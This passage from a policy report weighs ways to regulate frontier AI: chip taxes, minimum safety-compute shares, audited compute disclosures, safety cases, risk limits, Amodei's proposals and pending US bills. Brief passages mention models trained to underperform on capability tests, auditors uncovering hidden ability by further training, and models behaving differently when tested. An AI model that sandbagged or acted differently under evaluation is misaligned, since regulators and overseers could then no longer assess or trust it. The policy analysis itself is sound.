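A chip tax is also poorly targeted. A hospital would pay the same rate as a company training a dangerous model, and safety experiments would become more expensive too. In the model by Jensen and colleagues described earlier, more expensive compute makes a disaster less likely only if making systems safe becomes hard enough as their capability grows. A government could exempt chips used for safety, but it would then again have to distinguish safety research from capability research.

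The AI Futures Project's minimum could work partly like a levy, because a company could meet it by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. That would help academics who can't afford the experiments they want to run.

### Waste and changing risks

A company can comply with a minimum share by running experiments that achieve nothing. A minimum set in compute also favours large experiments over theory and governance work, which need few chips. OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so a 25% minimum would come to $12.5 billion that year. Publication would let outsiders see such waste but would not stop it. A minimum set in money would let companies hire people instead, though they could meet it by giving existing staff new job titles.

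A constant share also doesn't adjust as the danger changes. The AI Futures Project objects that a fixed limit on capability research adds most of its extra time while models are still fairly weak. The project prefers a late delay and Gan prefers an early one, but on either view the best share changes over time.

Regulators could adjust the minimums as capability rises, using a combined measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Companies might then train their models to do badly on the tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this by training a model further on the tested tasks and seeing whether hidden ability appeared.

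### What outsiders can check

Research that Gan cites suggests that monitoring chips could verify compliance with rules on large training runs. Checking the purpose of thousands of smaller experiments is much harder, and Anthropic says in its filing that it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload".

Larsen and Dean describe how companies could keep the records an auditor would need. Each company would log every job, including who ran it, on which chips, for how long, and with what code and data. People and AI systems would sort the jobs into capability research and other uses. The company would publish the audited totals, perhaps every two weeks.

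Each disclosure would describe about 30 projects that the company had not classed as capability research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If 10% of that compute was really for capability research, there is about a 4% chance that none of the 30 projects would reveal it. At 2%, that chance rises to 55%, but a company that kept misclassifying work at that rate would be very unlikely to go undetected for a year. These odds assume that the descriptions are honest and that readers can recognise capability research when they see it.

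Larsen and Dean want false reports to carry real penalties. They would first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that companies publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and later move them into financial filings. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

If that means 6% of all compute could be in the wrong category, a 5% safety minimum would be unenforceable, because a company could do no safety research and still appear to comply. Larger minimums are easier to enforce in this respect, though companies also have more reason to evade them. The same margin would let a company with a 15% cap on capability research secretly use 21%, which by Gan's square-root rule would make its research about 18% faster.

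In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every rule for slowing AI, including rules that don't mention compute, needs verified disclosures of how companies allocate their compute. Without them, a company banned from using its newest model for research could comply on the chips that inspectors watched and use its other chips to break the ban.

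### Safety cases and capability thresholds

Bengio and colleagues want developers to spend on safety and also to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Makers of aircraft and medical devices already make such cases. A developer would identify the hazards, explain its protections and show that the system would not cross agreed limits. A weak model would need only a simple case, so people who disagree about how advanced AI will become could still support the requirement.

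Such a rule sets spending indirectly. Anthropic earned about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter of 2026. If a new model would raise revenue by a fifth (an invented figure), each week of delay would cost $260 million in lost revenue. The company would gain by spending up to that much to finish its safety case a week earlier, and the regulator would not have to set a budget.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* applies this approach inside one company. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, even for a model it doesn't plan to release. OpenAI's leaders decide whether to accept an internal safety group's advice, and a board committee oversees them, so the company largely judges its own compliance.

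OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has written that the rapid rise of machine intelligence requires "extreme caution". OpenAI wants international standards for deciding when and how development should slow or stop. Security work delayed OpenAI's own research in the summer of 2026, which shows that a strict standard can significantly slow research even if it doesn't specify a budget.

The AI Futures Project proposes limiting risk directly. Independent assessors with employee-like access would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would average their estimates. In the project's example, three companies are each allowed an average risk of about 1% a month. Across the three companies, that would add up over 18 months to roughly the 40% chance of an AI takeover mentioned earlier. The project acknowledges that this risk is enormous and contrasts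 it with the limit for aircraft of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

A risk limit rewards precautions that a spending rule does not count, such as choosing a less efficient training method that keeps a model's reasoning readable. But it may not reward research that benefits only later models. Assessors would also face heavy pressure from the companies, and a hostile government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked. A compute limit that applies equally to all companies is harder to abuse in that way.

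### Amodei's proposals

On 30 November 2026, Amodei set out five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing the frontier. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the risk assessments would cover training and internal use as well as public release. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out the tests. The government could block training or use if a model's capabilities passed certain thresholds without a matching improvement in safeguards.

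A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the time for safety tests and better security. If a company trained a better model every four months, for example, a 90-day wait would leave its capability researchers using the previous model about three-quarters of the time. The AI Futures Project suggests a longer wait, perhaps nine months.

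Neither wait guarantees any safety research, since a company could spend the time preparing its next training run. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects smaller-scale research to recover some of the time lost to its voluntary delay. Companies could use such research in the same way during a legal waiting period.

Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) says that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic. Other critics find them too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for people to control. A ban would make the division of resources irrelevant for such systems, though someone would still have to decide which systems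 it covered.

### When the tests are weak

If a test is easier to cheat than to pass honestly, companies will spend money on cheating. For example, suppose a company may submit five slightly different versions of a dangerous model, each with a one-in-five chance of passing by luck. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 67%.

Honest tests can also fail. Bengio and colleagues warn that evaluations can reveal a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out, and that a model may behave differently during testing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in thezvi, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He points out that Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another for its own use.

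A regulator also needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require the American testing centre to evaluate models before release. The centre could not block a release, and a company could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. The centre's current budget is only about $10 million a year, so a company might just have to wait for the deadline to pass.

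### Bills before Congress

Quartz (2026) reports that in June Anthropic asked Congress to require independent tests and give the government power to block or delay dangerous releases. A month later, members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement in Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation explains that under the act, the largest developers would each hire a licensed assessor to judge their safety practices every six months.

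Letting companies choose their assessors gives the assessors a reason to be lenient. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that the bill tries to limit this by having Congress's audit office report every year on whether the assessors remain independent. Developers would also have to report losing control of a model within 72 hours, even if no harm resulted.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would also use licensed auditors. The Institute for Law & AI describes the bill as the product of negotiations between Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that large developers would have to publish a safety report before releasing a new frontier model. A stricter Senate proposal by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to go through an Energy Department testing programme before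 release, with daily fines for violations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

Representative Sam Liccardo has proposed rewards instead. The testing centre would identify the best safety practices in the industry, and a company whose model matched them would gain protection from liability under state law for that type of risk. The standard would rise as companies found better methods, but it might rise slowly if they realised that each improvement would make the protection harder to keep. Amodei opposes such exchanges and wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they comply with the new rules.

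Several proposals spare small developers by setting size thresholds:

| Proposal | Developers covered |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | Those that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, and have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion on AI R&D |
| Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Revenue over $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act, published safety framework | Revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion of development spending, over three years |
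| FRONTIER Act, independent assessments | Revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion of development spending, over three years |

A company's revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous its work is. Safe Superintelligence has reportedly raised $8 billion but has no product, so both bills in the table would probably not apply to it. Anthropic's framework would cover the company if it trained a large enough model and spent more than $1 billion on research. A minimum safety share would need a similar threshold, because a start-up with ten researchers could not run a useful safety programme with two or three of them.

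### Combining the rules

A law could combine compute disclosures, a low minimum share for safety research and a results test that companies must pass before further training or release. Disclosure is the easiest part to justify. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want rules that impose little burden if the feared risks don't materialise and that don't put cautious companies at a disadvantage. Requiring companies to log their compute comes much closer to meeting those conditions than requiring them to set aside a quarter of it for safety research.

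A fixed minimum share would often make no difference, because a company that had to use 15% of its compute on safety to pass a demanding test would already satisfy a 5% minimum. The minimum would matter if the test was too easy, or if companies neglected research that would help only with later models. It would work best as protection for that long-term research, while the test determined most of the other resources for safety.

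The government could also raise the minimum as the danger grew. The Institute for Progress proposes identifying in advance the kinds of automated AI research that could pose severe risks. A company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move resources from that research to serving customers or making further automation safer. Under this approach, a company could keep most of its compute for capability research until there was evidence that its models had become dangerous.

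Companies could adopt some of these rules without waiting for a law, but agreeing on them with competitors might be illegal. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow capability research as a conspiracy among competitors to restrict output. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection, so companies may need Congress to permit an agreement even if they all want one. A company could already publish how it uses its own compute, since that requires no such agreement.
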